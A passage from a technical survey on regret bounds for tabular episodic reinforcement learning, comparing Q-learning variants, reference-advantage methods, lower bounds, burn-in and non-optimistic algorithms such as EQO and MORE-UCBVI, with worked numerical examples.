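Q̄ₕ(s, a) − Q★ₕ(s, a) = Σ wᵢ · [(V̄ − V★)(s′ᵢ) + (V★(s′ᵢ) − PV★) + bᵢ], summing over i = 1, …, t.

Here s′ᵢ is the next state at the i-th visit, the value functions are those of step h + 1, and V̄ is the agent's estimate at the time of that visit.

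By the induction hypothesis, the estimates at the next step were optimistic in every earlier episode, so the first term is nonnegative. The second term is zero-mean noise because V★ is fixed. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality shows that its weighted sum is at least −c√(H³L/t) with high probability. The weighted sum of the bonuses is between c√(H³L/t) and twice that amount, so it is large enough to offset the noise.

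Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *UCB Momentum Q-learning*, point out that Q-learning can avoid the S² in the lower-order term of UCBVI, a model-based method. UCBVI has this factor because V̄ depends on the same data as the estimated transition probabilities. A Q-learning agent fixes V̄ₕ₊₁ before it draws the next state, so each target is correct on average given the past. Jin and colleagues' proof for the simpler bonus has a lower-order term of only H²SA.

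### The price in regret

Summing the bonuses over all visits at one step gives order √(H³SAK), so the total over H steps is of order √(H⁵SAK), up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues write this as √(H⁴SAT), with T = KH. The rate is √H times that of UCBVI with a Hoeffding bonus, entirely because of the extra noise.

The second version of the algorithm also tracks the variance of the next state's value, which requires storing only a few more numbers per entry, and uses a Bernstein bonus. The law of total variance then removes a factor of √H from the regret bound, as it does with a model. The bound becomes √(H⁴SAK) + √(H⁹S³A³), whose leading term is still a factor of √H above the optimal rate.

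For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the leading term of the regret bound is 2 million for the first version and 632,000 for the Bernstein version, and the optimal rate is 200,000. The Bernstein bound also has a second term, which is 8 million in this example, where the most any agent can lose is 10 million. This second term is larger than the leading term until about 160 million episodes. Jin and colleagues were unsure whether it is unavoidable or a by-product of their proof.

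Classical Q-learning, which has no bonus, had no comparable bound until Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) proved one for discounted problems without episodes in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. With Boltzmann exploration at a falling temperature, their regret bound is close to linear if the gaps between actions are small. With a mixture of Boltzmann and ε-greedy exploration, it is about N^(9/10) after N steps, whatever the gaps. For a million steps, N^(9/10) is about 250,000 and √N is 1,000. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that classical Q-learning must do this badly, but no one has proved a bound near √N for it.

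### Splitting the value into a reference and a remainder

The remaining factor of √H comes from old targets that the agent has to forget because the value estimates in them were out of date. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition*, remove it by splitting the next state's value into two parts:

V̄ = V_ref + (V̄ − V_ref).

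V_ref, the reference, is a rough estimate of V★ that the agent stops updating at some point. Because V_ref then stays fixed, the agent can average V_ref(s′) over all its visits. The remainder V̄ − V_ref, called the advantage, keeps changing, so the agent averages it over only the most recent 1/H of the visits. If V_ref is accurate, the advantage is small and so is its noise.

Suppose H = 10, an entry has 10,000 visits and the reference is within 1 of V̄. Ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating V̄ directly from the latest 1,000 visits gives an error of order 10/√1,000 = 0.32. With the split, the reference part has an error of order 10/√10,000 = 0.1 and the remainder has an error of order 1/√1,000 = 0.03.

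The agent needs no model for this, only running averages of V_ref(s′) and its square for each entry. It does not store the individual next states, so it cannot recompute these averages if the reference changes. It therefore has to decide when to fix the reference.

In UCB-Advantage, the algorithm of Zhang, Zhou and Ji, the agent fixes the reference for a state after a set number of visits. The algorithm uses stages instead of a gradual learning rate. An entry's first stage is H visits long, and each later stage is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. The agent updates the entry only at the end of a stage, using that stage's visits. The algorithm's regret is of order √(H³SAK), the optimal rate, once K is large enough. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that K must be at least S⁶A⁴H²⁷,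 which is about 10^35 episodes in the running example. One cause is that the agent fixes a state's reference only after on the order of SAH⁶ visits, or 40 million.

### Settling the reference earlier

Li and colleagues use the data to decide when the reference is good enough. In their algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, the agent keeps a second Q-learning table, updated with the bonus subtracted, so it has a lower estimate of V★ as well as an upper one, much as in EULER. The reference for a state follows V̄ until the two estimates are within 1 of each other, and then stays fixed. Since V★ lies between them, the reference is then at most 1 too high. The regret is of order √(H³SAK) + H⁶SA, and memory stays proportional to SAH.

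UCBMQ, an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues, uses no reference. Its learning rate is about 1/t, so it weights all past targets about equally, and a second term corrects the old ones. For each entry, the agent stores the mixture of past value functions behind its current estimate. At each visit, it compares this mixture with the latest V̄ at the new next state and moves the estimate by about H/t times the difference. The large factor H/t adds little noise because the difference shrinks as the estimates converge. The regret is of order √(H³SAK) + H⁴SA. However, storing a whole value function for each entry takes as much memory as a model. Li and colleagues therefore do not count UCBMQ as model-free, since the usual definition requires less memory than a model.

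The table gives the rates in episodes, with logarithms and constants left out. The last column uses 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Numbers stored | Optimal rate from | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Hoeffding bonus | √(H⁵SAK) | SAH | never | – |
| Q-learning, Bernstein bonus | √(H⁴SAK) | SAH | never | – |
| UCB-Advantage | √(H³SAK) | SAH | K ≥ S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 3 × 10^35 |
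| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | √(H³SAK) | SAH | K ≥ SAH⁹ | 40 billion |
| UCBMQ | √(H³SAK) | S²AH | K ≥ SAH⁵ | 4 million |

Q-EarlySettled-Advantage can change its policy after every episode, which is a problem when deploying a new policy is expensive. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) fixes this by playing in rounds and keeping the policy fixed within each one. A round ends when the visits to any entry during the round reach 1/(H(H + 1)) of that entry's earlier visits. With H = 10, the round ends after 100 more visits to an entry that had 11,000 before it. The number of policy changes therefore grows only logarithmically with K. The regret bound is smaller than that of Q-EarlySettled-Advantage by a logarithmic factor, but it still reaches the optimal rate only once K is of order SAH⁹.

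That dependence on H was still the best known in late 2026. Chen and colleagues write that the best known model-free methods do not achieve optimal regret over the full range of sample sizes, whereas a model-based method achieves it for every K. They cite the 2021 result of Li and colleagues as the best so far in the number of episodes needed, and leave open whether any model-free method can close the gap while keeping its memory advantage.

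## How close optimistic algorithms come to the best possible regret

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can guarantee less than a certain amount of regret. For stage-dependent transitions, it is of order √(H³SAK). Jin and colleagues sketched the argument in 2018, and Domingues and colleagues worked out a complete proof with a constant:

for every algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected regret over K ≥ SAH episodes is at least √(H³SAK)/(48√6).

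The hard problem may differ from one algorithm to the next. No single problem is hard for every algorithm, because an agent that always plays the same policy has no regret on a problem where that policy is best.

### The hard problem

Domingues and colleagues build a bandit into a decision problem. A small version has 8 states, 4 actions and 12 steps. The states are a waiting state, a root, four "leaves", a good state and a bad state. An episode runs as follows:

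1. The agent starts in the waiting state. At each step it can stay or leave, and it must leave by step 4.
2. Leaving takes it to the root, where its action decides which of the four leaves it reaches.
3. At the leaf, the agent picks one of four actions, which sends it to the good or the bad state with probability 1/2 each. For a single combination of step, leaf and action, the probability of the good state is 1/2 + ε.
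4. The agent stays in that state until the end of the episode. From step 7 on, the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives nothing.

The agent chooses one of four steps at which to stop waiting, one of four leaves and one of four actions, which gives 64 combinations. The total reward in each episode is 6 or 0. In effect, the agent faces a 64-armed bandit in which 63 arms have a mean reward of 3 and one has a mean reward of 3 + 6ε. Rewards start at step 7 no matter when the agent stops waiting, so waiting does not reduce the total reward. Trying one combination gives no information about the others.

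The agent soon finds the better machine if ε is large, and loses little by missing it if ε is tiny. The worst case is an ε in between, just too small for the agent to detect with the data it has. Telling 1/2 + ε from 1/2 takes on the order of 1/ε² tries, and K episodes allow only K/64 tries per machine, so the worst ε is of order √(64/K). For a million episodes, the proof sets ε to about 0.0028. An agent that never finds the better machine then loses 0.017 per episode, or about 16,700 in total. The proof shows that every algorithm loses about half of that, 8,200, on at least one of the 64 versions of the problem.

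When transitions can differ between steps, there are on the order of HSA combinations of step, state and action. A bandit with HSA arms and rewards between 0 and 1 has regret of order √(HSAK). Here the outcome of one choice lasts for most of the episode, so each mistake can lose up to H times as much reward, which raises the regret to order √(H³SAK). With time-homogeneous transitions, the better action would be equally good at every step, which leaves SA combinations and regret of order √(H²SAK).

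The condition K ≥ SAH matters because total regret cannot exceed HK. When K is below SAH, which is 400 in the running example of 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the agent has fewer episodes than table entries. In that case √(H³SAK) is larger than HK, so the lower bound is of order HK instead.

The constant in the lower bound is small. In the running example, √(H³SAK) is 200,000 after a million episodes, but the theorem proves only that the regret on some problem is at least about 1,700. Researchers call an algorithm minimax-optimal if its regret grows with S, A, H and K in the same way as the lower bound, even if the constants differ.

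### The algorithms compared

Most papers hide both constants and logarithms in their regret bounds. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) wrote out the logarithms for ten algorithms whose regret otherwise matches the lower bound. Four of the ten come from papers that assume time-homogeneous transitions, so their bounds need converting to the time-inhomogeneous setting. For UCBVI, Azar and colleagues prove a leading term of 30HL√(SAK), where L is a logarithm. The conversion multiplies this by √H, giving 30L√(H³SAK).

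The table also includes two bounds from other papers. The first is Azar and colleagues' bound for the Hoeffding version of UCBVI. The second is for posterior sampling (PSRL), in which the agent draws one model at random from those its data make plausible and follows that model's best policy. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves the PSRL bound for Bayesian regret, which is an average over problems drawn from the agent's prior beliefs. The bounds in the other rows hold for every problem of the given size.

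| Algorithm | Leading term | Logarithmic factor | Optimistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus (2017) | √(H⁴SAK) | log K | Yes |
| UCBVI, Bernstein bonus (2017) | √(H³SAK) | log K | Yes |
| EULER (2019) | √(H³SAK) | (log K)³ | Yes |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | √(H³SAK) | √(log K) | Yes |
| MVP (2020) | √(H³SAK) | log K | Yes |
| UCBMQ (2021) | √(H³SAK) | (log K)^1.5 | Yes |
| SSR (2022) | √(H³SAK) | (log K)^1.5 | Yes |
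| OPSRL (2022) | √(H³SAK) | (log K)^1.5 | Yes |
| Modified MVP (2023) | √(H³SAK) | (log K)^2.5 | Yes |
| EQO (2025) | √(H³SAK) | √(log(HSA) · log K) | No |
| PSRL (2026 bound, Bayesian regret) | √(H³SAK) | log K | No |
| MORE-UCBVI (2026) | √(H³SAK) | none | No |
| Lower bound | √(H³SAK) | none | – |

The regret bound for UCB-Advantage has an additional term of √(H³K) · (log K)^1.5, which does not depend on S or A. SSR and OPSRL randomise their estimates but keep them high enough to count as optimistic. EQO and MORE-UCBVI let their estimates fall somewhat below the true values.

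After a million episodes, log K is 13.8, so the logarithmic factors in the table range from 3.7 for UCB-Advantage to about 2,600 for EULER. A Bernstein bonus improves on a Hoeffding bonus by a factor of √H, which is only 3.2 when H is 10. EULER therefore has a worse bound in the running example than UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus. But these are upper bounds, and the high power of the logarithm may come more from the proof than from the algorithm.

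### Burn-in

A regret bound usually has a leading term that grows as √K and a remainder that barely grows with K. The burn-in is the number of episodes before the leading term outweighs the remainder. For UCBVI, the bound is of order √(H³SAK) + S²AH³. The two terms are equal when K = S³AH³, which is 4 million episodes in the running example.

After a million episodes, the leading term is 200,000 and the remainder is 400,000. After 10,000 episodes, the remainder is also 400,000, four times the largest possible loss of 100,000, so the bound is uninformative. The rate √(H³SAK) describes UCBVI's guarantee only after many episodes.

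The burn-in length depends mostly on the number of states. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the remainders of earlier algorithms. The last two columns of the table below use 4 actions and 10 steps.

| Algorithm | Remainder | Optimal rate from K = | With 10 states | With 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | S²AH³ | S³AH³ | 4 million | 4 trillion |
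| EULER | S²AH³ + S^1.5 · AH^3.5 | S²AH³(√S + √H)² | 16 million | 4.8 trillion |
| UCBMQ | SAH⁴ | SAH⁵ | 4 million | 400 million |
| MVP | S²AH² | S³AH | 40,000 | 40 billion |

The authors print EULER's threshold without the square, but the square follows from the regret bound in the same row of their table.

With 1,000 states, the lower bound does not rule out an algorithm that reaches the optimal rate after SAH = 40,000 episodes, but the best algorithm in this table needs 400 million. Before 2023, nobody knew whether this gap came from weak algorithms or a loose lower bound.

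Burn-in also affects how many episodes it takes to find a good policy. To get within ε of the best policy, UCBVI needs on the order of SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε episodes. For ε = 1 in the running example, the first term is 40,000 and the second is 400,000.

These thresholds omit constants and logarithms, which can matter more than the formula. For the time-homogeneous version of the running example, the formula gives UCBVI a threshold of H²S³A = 400,000 episodes. With the constants and logarithms in Azar and colleagues' theorem and δ = 0.01, the leading term exceeds the remainder only after about 5 trillion episodes.

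### Separating the estimates from the data

UCBVI's remainder arises because V̄ depends on the same data as the estimated transition probabilities, and the proof has to correct for this. The correction is small only when V̄ is close to V★, which is not the case early in learning.

Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in in 2023 by bounding the error for V̄ directly. Their proof uses the fact that, with stage-dependent transitions, the estimated probabilities at step h and V̄ₕ₊₁ are linked only through the visit counts. The agent estimates the probabilities from transitions at step h and calculates V̄ₕ₊₁ from transitions at later steps. However, what it saw at step h influenced the policies it played, and therefore how often it visited each later entry.

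The argument then has three parts:

- Suppose that someone drew K next states for every entry before the first episode, and that the agent uses them up in order. This changes nothing about how the agent learns.
- Suppose also that the schedule of visit counts was fixed in advance. Then V̄ₕ₊₁ depends only on samples from later steps and is independent of the samples at step h. The standard inequalities apply, with no extra factor of S.
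- The schedule is not really fixed in advance, so the proof applies a union bound over all possible schedules.

The third part fails for UCBVI because the agent updates its estimates after every episode, and the number of schedules grows exponentially with K. The proof therefore builds on MVP, which updates an entry's estimates only when its visit count reaches a power of 2. Each entry changes at most log₂ K times, so there are at most (4SAHK)^(SAH log₂ K + 1) schedules.

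That number is still huge, but the union bound depends only on its logarithm, which is SAH up to logarithmic factors. Because the inequality bounds the sum of the errors over all SAH entries at once, the union bound contributes about 1 per entry, compared with about S per entry for an argument that covers every possible function of the next state.

A modified version of MVP discards older data. When an entry reaches 1,024 visits, for example, the agent re-estimates its transition probabilities from visits 513 to 1,024 and keeps that estimate until visit 2,048. This increases the error by at most a constant factor, and the estimates remain optimistic throughout.

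The resulting regret is at most of order

min{√(SAH³K · log⁵(SAHK/δ)), HK}

for every K from 1 upwards. Apart from logarithms, this matches the lower bound over the whole range, and a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for any ε. The proof covers only problems with stage-dependent transitions.

The drawback of this argument is its large logarithmic factors. With 10 states and a million episodes, the union bound over schedules adds about 425 per entry, while covering all functions of the next state adds only about 7. The new argument gives a smaller term once there are more than about 700 states. The proof also uses the trivial bound HK until K exceeds 4,000 SAH times a product of logarithms, which takes roughly 90 trillion episodes in the running example with δ = 0.01. "No burn-in" therefore describes how the bound scales with S, A and H, and does not mean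 that the bound is useful after a few hundred episodes.

No algorithm yet matches the lower bound in both its leading term and its burn-in. MORE-UCBVI has no logarithm in its leading term, but its remainder is H³S²A(log K)², so its burn-in is at least as long as UCBVI's. Zamir and colleagues name a smaller remainder as a goal for future work.

### Does a longer episode make learning harder?

When each step can give a reward of up to 1, regret grows with H partly because longer episodes have more reward to lose. Capping the total reward of an episode at 1 removes this effect. For time-homogeneous transitions, the optimal rate then falls from √(H²SAK) to √(SAK), which does not depend on H. This is also the optimal rate for contextual bandits, which require no planning. For stage-dependent transitions, the optimal rate under the cap is √(HSAK).

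In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that long episodes make learning harder even with time-homogeneous transitions, and that regret must be at least of order √(SAHK). Ruosong Wang and colleagues disproved this in 2020 with an algorithm whose guarantee depends only logarithmically on H, but which takes exponential time. MVP then achieved a similar result efficiently. Zhang and colleagues bound its regret by (√(SAK) + S²A) times powers of log(SAHK).

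MVP's largest improvement is in the remainder. On the same scale, UCBVI has a remainder of S²AH, which is 400,000 with 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 1,000 steps. Since an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, UCBVI's bound is uninformative for the first 400,000 episodes. MVP's remainder in this example is 400, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the last logarithm of H, which enters the usual proof in two places.

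One source of log H is the sum of 1/n over all visits to a state-action pair, where n is the visit count. In a time-homogeneous problem, the agent can visit the same pair up to H times in one episode, so the sum can grow like log H. An earlier method by Zhang, Ji and Du avoids this by collecting enough samples at the start that the visit counts can later grow only by a factor that does not depend on H. The sum then grows only with the logarithm of that factor.

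The other source of log H is the number of value functions. The transition probabilities are the same at every step, but V★ₕ changes with the number of remaining steps. The agent's estimates have to be accurate for all H of these functions, and a union bound over them adds log H. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that V★ₕ(s) never rises as h increases, since fewer remaining steps leave less reward to collect. If the proof rounds all values down to multiples of 0.1, the rounded value of each state can fall at most 10 times over the episode. With 10 states, there are then at most 101 different rounded value functions, however long the episode is.

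Plain rounding can create variance where there was almost none. For example, 0.499 and 0.501 are nearly equal, but they round down to 0.4 and 0.5. The algorithm therefore treats values close to the average separately and rounds only those further away. The resulting bonus keeps the estimates optimistic.

The regret is at most of order √(SAK) · log(SAK/δ) + S⁸A³ · log²(SAK/δ), which does not depend on H. The best earlier bound without H had a leading term of √(S⁹A³K). With 10 states and 4 actions, that term is 40,000 times as large as √(SAK).

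The remainder S⁸A³ is 6.4 billion in the same example, so the bound is uninformative for the first 6.4 billion episodes. The leading term exceeds the remainder only after about 10^18 episodes. For episodes of a million steps, log H is only 13.8, and MVP's bound stays the smaller of the two until about 10^17 episodes. The result therefore matters mainly for theory. It shows that, given enough episodes, worst-case regret does not depend on episode length, as long as the transitions are the same at every step.

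### Were all low-regret algorithms optimistic?

In 2019 Simchowitz and Jamieson called optimism the dominant approach to finite-horizon problems and wrote that "all recent low-regret algorithms are optimistic", though elsewhere in the paper they wrote "nearly all". They cited five papers from 2017 to 2019, including those on UCBVI, EULER and Q-learning with a bonus.

The stronger claim was fair if "low regret" meant a guarantee for every problem of a given size, but it was already too strong if Bayesian guarantees count. Posterior sampling was the main rival, and Azar and colleagues had noted in 2017 that its guarantees covered only Bayesian regret. Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia proved a worst-case bound that same year, but for a version that takes the maximum over several sampled models, which makes it optimistic.

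Optimistic algorithms dominated mainly because their regret bounds were easier to prove. Optimism removes the unknown V★ from the regret, so the designer only has to find a bonus that covers the error of each entry. Without optimism, the designer also has to bound the underestimates along the best policy's path. Nobody had shown that algorithms without optimism must have higher regret.

By late 2026 the claim no longer holds. Eight of the ten algorithms in Zamir and colleagues' comparison are optimistic. The exceptions are EQO, from 2025, and their own MORE-UCBVI, the only one of the ten that matches the lower bound without an extra logarithmic factor. Goo and Hong's result for posterior sampling is perhaps more telling, because Malcolm Strens proposed the algorithm in 2000 and only the proof of the optimal rate is new. Optimistic algorithms therefore led partly because researchers could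 analyse them.

The bound without burn-in and the horizon-free bound with the optimal leading term both rely on optimism, so optimistic algorithms still have the best guarantees in those two respects. This is not true of the logarithm in the leading term. A bonus that keeps every estimate optimistic in every episode usually contains a factor of √(log K) that does not shrink as visits accumulate. Zamir and colleagues argue that this factor makes the bonus larger than necessary and that no sharper analysis can remove the resulting extra regret. They cite Anand Kalvit and Assaf Zeevi's proof that the bandit algorithm UCB, whose bonus contains the same kind of fixed logarithm, has an extra logarithmic factor in its worst-case regret.

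## Algorithms whose estimates may fall below the true value

To stay optimistic throughout a run, an agent needs a bonus that covers even very unlikely errors, so the bonus contains the logarithm log(K/δ). The square root of this logarithm multiplies the leading term of the regret. With a million episodes and δ = 1/K, the logarithm is 27.6 and its square root is 5.3. In the running example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this raises the leading term from 200,000 to about 1.05 million. A larger δ hardly helps, since the square root is still 4.3 when δ = 0.01.

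Much of this certainty brings little benefit. Suppose an action leads to a state of value 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. The standard error of its average is 0.05. The leading term of a Bernstein bonus with the logarithm above is 0.37, more than seven standard errors. With a bonus of just one standard error, the estimate would be too low about 16% of the time, and the average shortfall, counted as zero when the estimate is not too low, would be only 0.004.

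An underestimate can last, so a designer has to assume that the agent loses the shortfall in every remaining episode. This is acceptable if the shortfall is small enough. In the running example, the optimal rate √(H³SAK) is already an average loss of 0.2 per episode over a million episodes, so values that are 0.2 too low at most double that loss.

### EQO: one constant divided by the visit count

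Lee and Oh (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism*, turned this into an algorithm. EQO (Exploration via Quasi-Optimism) runs the same backward calculation as UCBVI but uses the bonus c/n, where n is the visit count and c is the same number for every state and action. It does not estimate any variances. For a known number of episodes and time-homogeneous transitions, the constant is

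c = max{7Hℓ₁, 1.4H√(Kℓ₁/(SAℓ₂))}, with ℓ₁ = ln(24HSA/δ) and ℓ₂ = ln(1 + KH/(SA)).

In the running example with time-homogeneous transitions and δ = 0.01, c is about 2,330. After 1,000 visits, EQO's bonus is 2.3 and the Hoeffding bonus is 1.1. After 10,000 visits, they are 0.23 and 0.35. After 250,000 visits, the average per state-action pair, they are 0.009 and 0.07. EQO therefore explores more than a Hoeffding agent at first and much less later.

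A bonus that shrinks like 1/n eventually falls below the estimation error, which shrinks like 1/√n. For the action worth 0 or 10, the bonus falls below the standard error after about 217,000 visits, when both are about 0.011.

To bound the shortfall, Lee and Oh use a form of Freedman's inequality, which extends Bernstein's inequality to data that an agent collects adaptively. For any λ between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated average of V★ is, with high probability, at most

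(λ/(4H)) · Var(V★ₕ₊₁) + 3Hℓ₁/(λn).

The bonus covers the second term, with something to spare for other errors. Nothing covers the first term, so it can lower the estimate. The proof follows these uncovered terms through the episode:

1. By the Bellman equation, the shortfall at one step is at most the uncovered variance term plus the average shortfall at the next step.
2. Repeating this to the end of the episode adds up the variance terms along the best policy's path.
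3. The variances on that path add up to at most H², by the same argument that saved a factor of √H for Bernstein bonuses. The uncovered terms therefore total at most λH/4.

The average in the first step uses estimated probabilities, and correcting for this makes the constant larger. The final result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V̄ₕ(s) + 1.5λH ≥ V★ₕ(s) for every state, step and episode, where λ = 7Hℓ₁/c.

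Lee and Oh call this property quasi-optimism. It allows large underestimates when data are limited. If the largest possible value is 10, an estimate may be up to 6.2 too low for a million episodes, where λ is 0.41, and up to 0.73 too low for 100 million.

Choosing λ means weighing two losses. The underestimates add regret of order λHK, and the bonuses add regret of order HSA/λ, up to logarithms. The two are equal when λ is of order √(SA/K), which leads to the bound

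Regret(K) ≤ 38H√(SAKℓ₁ℓ₂) + 256HS²A · ℓ₃(1 + ℓ₂),

where ℓ₃ is another logarithm. For stage-dependent transitions, the leading term becomes √(H³SAK), with the same two logarithms under the root, and the remainder becomes H³S²A. Only one of the two logarithms grows appreciably with K. In the comparison by Zamir and colleagues, EQO's factor of √(log(HSA) · log K) is 9.1 after a million episodes, against 13.8 for UCBVI. The constants are still large. In the time-homogeneous example, the bound is below the largest possible loss only after about 67 million episodes.

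Lee and Oh require only that the optimal values and the individual rewards lie between 0 and H, which is a weaker assumption than earlier results needed. Azar and colleagues assumed that every reward is at most 1, and the analyses of EULER and MVP capped the total reward of an episode.

An agent that only needs a policy within ε of the best can keep λ fixed at ε/(8H). Its value estimates are then at most 3ε/16 below the true values. When the bound is converted to stage-dependent transitions, the agent plays a policy more than ε worse than the best in at most about H³SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

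### How EQO performed in experiments

Lee and Oh first tested EQO on RiverSwim, a chain of states with a current that pushes the agent to the left. In the middle of the river, swimming right moves the agent forward with probability 0.35, leaves it in place with probability 0.6 and moves it back with probability 0.05. The reward is 0.005 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The chains had 10, 20, 30 and 40 states, and each episode had four times as many steps as the chain had states. Each algorithm ran ten times for 100,000 episodes. They compared EQO with UCRL2, UCBVI with a Bernstein bonus, EULER, MVP and ORLC, a 2019 algorithm that also computes lower estimates.

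EQO did best, and only ORLC came close, on the small chains. On the longest chain, EQO was the only algorithm whose regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. When every algorithm could use the fact that rewards are at most 1 per step, all improved and EQO stayed ahead.

Every algorithm used the parameters from its own theory, so the results depend as much on the size of the proven constants as on the shape of the bonus. In the running example, EQO's bonus stays above the largest possible value for 233 visits, whereas UCBVI's published Hoeffding bonus does so for about 33,000. The test shows that EQO performs best when each algorithm is run exactly as its proof prescribes, but it is weaker evidence that EQO would beat a tuned UCBVI.

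The speed advantage is smaller than the paper suggests. EQO was fastest on the chains with 20 and 30 states, but MVP was slightly faster on the other two. With 40 states, a run took 6,687 seconds for MVP, 6,713 for EQO and 22,594 for UCRL2.

The second test used a deterministic environment in which only the last action gives a reward. An agent that has followed the best path can get 0.5, compared with at most 0.02 for an agent that has left it. Over 500,000 episodes, EQO with its theoretical constant beat every algorithm except ORLC. A tuned EQO had by far the lowest regret, but the researchers did not tune the other algorithms and concede that the comparison may be unfair. They argue that EQO is easier to tune because it has a single parameter, while ORLC's bonuses contain at least twenty terms.

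In the third test, they tuned every algorithm and added posterior sampling to the comparison. The two environments were tabular versions of the Atari game Freeway, with 198 states, and of a grid world called KeyCorridor, with 169 states. Lee and Oh chose these two because most other available games had too many states for a table or were so easy that a greedy agent did best. They describe EQO's performance over 5,000 episodes as "competitive", a more modest result than on RiverSwim.

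### MORE-UCBVI: a logarithm that shrinks

EQO's regret bound still contains √(log K). Zamir and colleagues removed this factor by adapting MOSS, which Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2009 to remove the logarithm for bandits. MOSS replaces the fixed log(1/δ) in the bonus with log(1/(nδ)), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. The logarithm shrinks as n grows and, with δ of order 1/K, vanishes once n is of order K.

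In MORE-UCBVI, the main part of the bonus is

√((64v/n) · log(B/(nv))), with B = HK/(SA),

where v is a deliberately high estimate of the variance of the next state's value and the logarithm is never allowed to fall below 1. In the running example B is 250,000. The table shows the logarithm for the smallest possible v, which is 2, and for the action worth 0 or 10, whose v is 50. It leaves out a correction to v that fades as visits accumulate.

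| Visits n | Fixed logarithm, δ = 1/K | MORE-UCBVI, v = 2 | MORE-UCBVI, v = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 27.6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 27.6 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm uses the larger of this expression and 4,096H²SL/n, where L = log(10HS²AK⁴). The second expression protects the agent while data are scarce. Its logarithm is fixed, but the expression shrinks like 1/n, so it adds only to the remainder of the regret bound.

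The bonus is so small that some estimates will be too low, so the proof cannot discard V★ as it does for an optimistic agent. Zamir and colleagues bound the expected regret by the sum of two terms. The first, for underestimation, is the total amount by which V̄ at the start of an episode falls below V★. The second, for overestimation, is the total of the positive surpluses along the agent's path.

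### The stability lemma

Like MVP, MORE-UCBVI never lowers an estimate when a value at the next step rises. But its bonus does not always cover the error at V★, so estimates at the next step may already be too low. The proof has to show that such shortfalls do not grow on their way back to the start. For any two value functions V and V′ between 0 and H, Zamir and colleagues prove that

P̂V + b(V) ≥ P̂V′ + b(V′) − (1 + 1/(16H)) · P̂(V′ − V)₊,

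where b(V) is the bonus computed from V, and (V′ − V)₊ is V′ − V where that is positive and zero elsewhere. They apply this stability lemma with V = V̄ and V′ = V★. Suppose an action leads to a bad state on 10% of visits, and the agent's value for that state is 1 too low while all its other values are right. With H = 10, this lowers the estimate for the action by at most 0.101. Nearly optimistic values at one step therefore make the values at the step before nearly optimistic, and this takes the place of the usual induction.

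The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. The proof uses half of the bonus to replace the estimated probabilities by the true ones. This raises the factor per step to 1 + 1/(4H), which multiplies to less than 1.29 over a whole episode.
2. Following the inequality back to the start then gives a sum of the new shortfalls at each entry, weighted by the probability that the best policy reaches the entry. These weights depend on the problem and not on the data, so it is enough to bound the average shortfall of each entry separately. A guarantee for all entries at once, which would bring back a logarithm, is unnecessary.
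3. The average shortfall of an entry is at most of order Var/√B. The variances along the best policy's path add up to order H², so the shortfall at the start is of order H²/√B.

In the running example, H²/√B is 0.2 per episode, or 200,000 over a million episodes, which equals the loss that the optimal rate allows.

The bonuses cost about as much. Each entry adds bonuses of order √B = 500 while its logarithm is above 1, which makes 200,000 for the 400 entries, and later visits add a similar amount. Dividing by v inside the logarithm matters here. Without it, the bound on the bonuses would be larger by a factor of H. The number B acts as an exploration budget. If it were four times as large, the 200,000 that the entries add early on would double and the cost of underestimating would halve. Together these bounds give

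expected regret ≤ O(√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)²).

The leading term contains no logarithm and matches the lower bound up to a constant. Zamir and colleagues credit ChatGPT with help in putting the variance inside the logarithm, which removed a factor of log H, and with help on the stability lemma, which removed a factor of log S.

### What the result leaves out

The remainder is so large that, even without constants, the leading term overtakes it only after about 2.7 trillion episodes in the running example. With the constants included, the expression 4,096H²SL/n stays above 10, the largest possible value, until an entry has about 27 million visits. An entry can have at most a million visits in a million episodes, so all estimates would stay at their maximum for the entire run, and the agent would choose its actions by breaking ties. Zamir and colleagues write that their constants could probably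 be much smaller.

The agent must also know K in advance, because B and L depend on it. One version of EQO does not need K. It updates c whenever the episode number reaches a power of two and keeps all its data. Zamir and colleagues also assume that starting states come from a fixed distribution, while EQO's bound allows the environment to choose them in response to the agent.

Finally, the bound holds only for expected regret. Since regret is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a run's regret exceeds ten times the average with probability at most 1/10. This is much weaker than the guarantees for UCBVI and EQO, which hold with probability 1 − δ. When the aim is a single good policy, the agent can obtain a high-probability guarantee by running the algorithm several times, picking a random policy from each run, testing these policies and keeping the best. Zamir and colleagues show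 that, for small ε and a δ that is not extremely small, this takes on the order of H³SA · log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound.

### Average regret and unlucky runs
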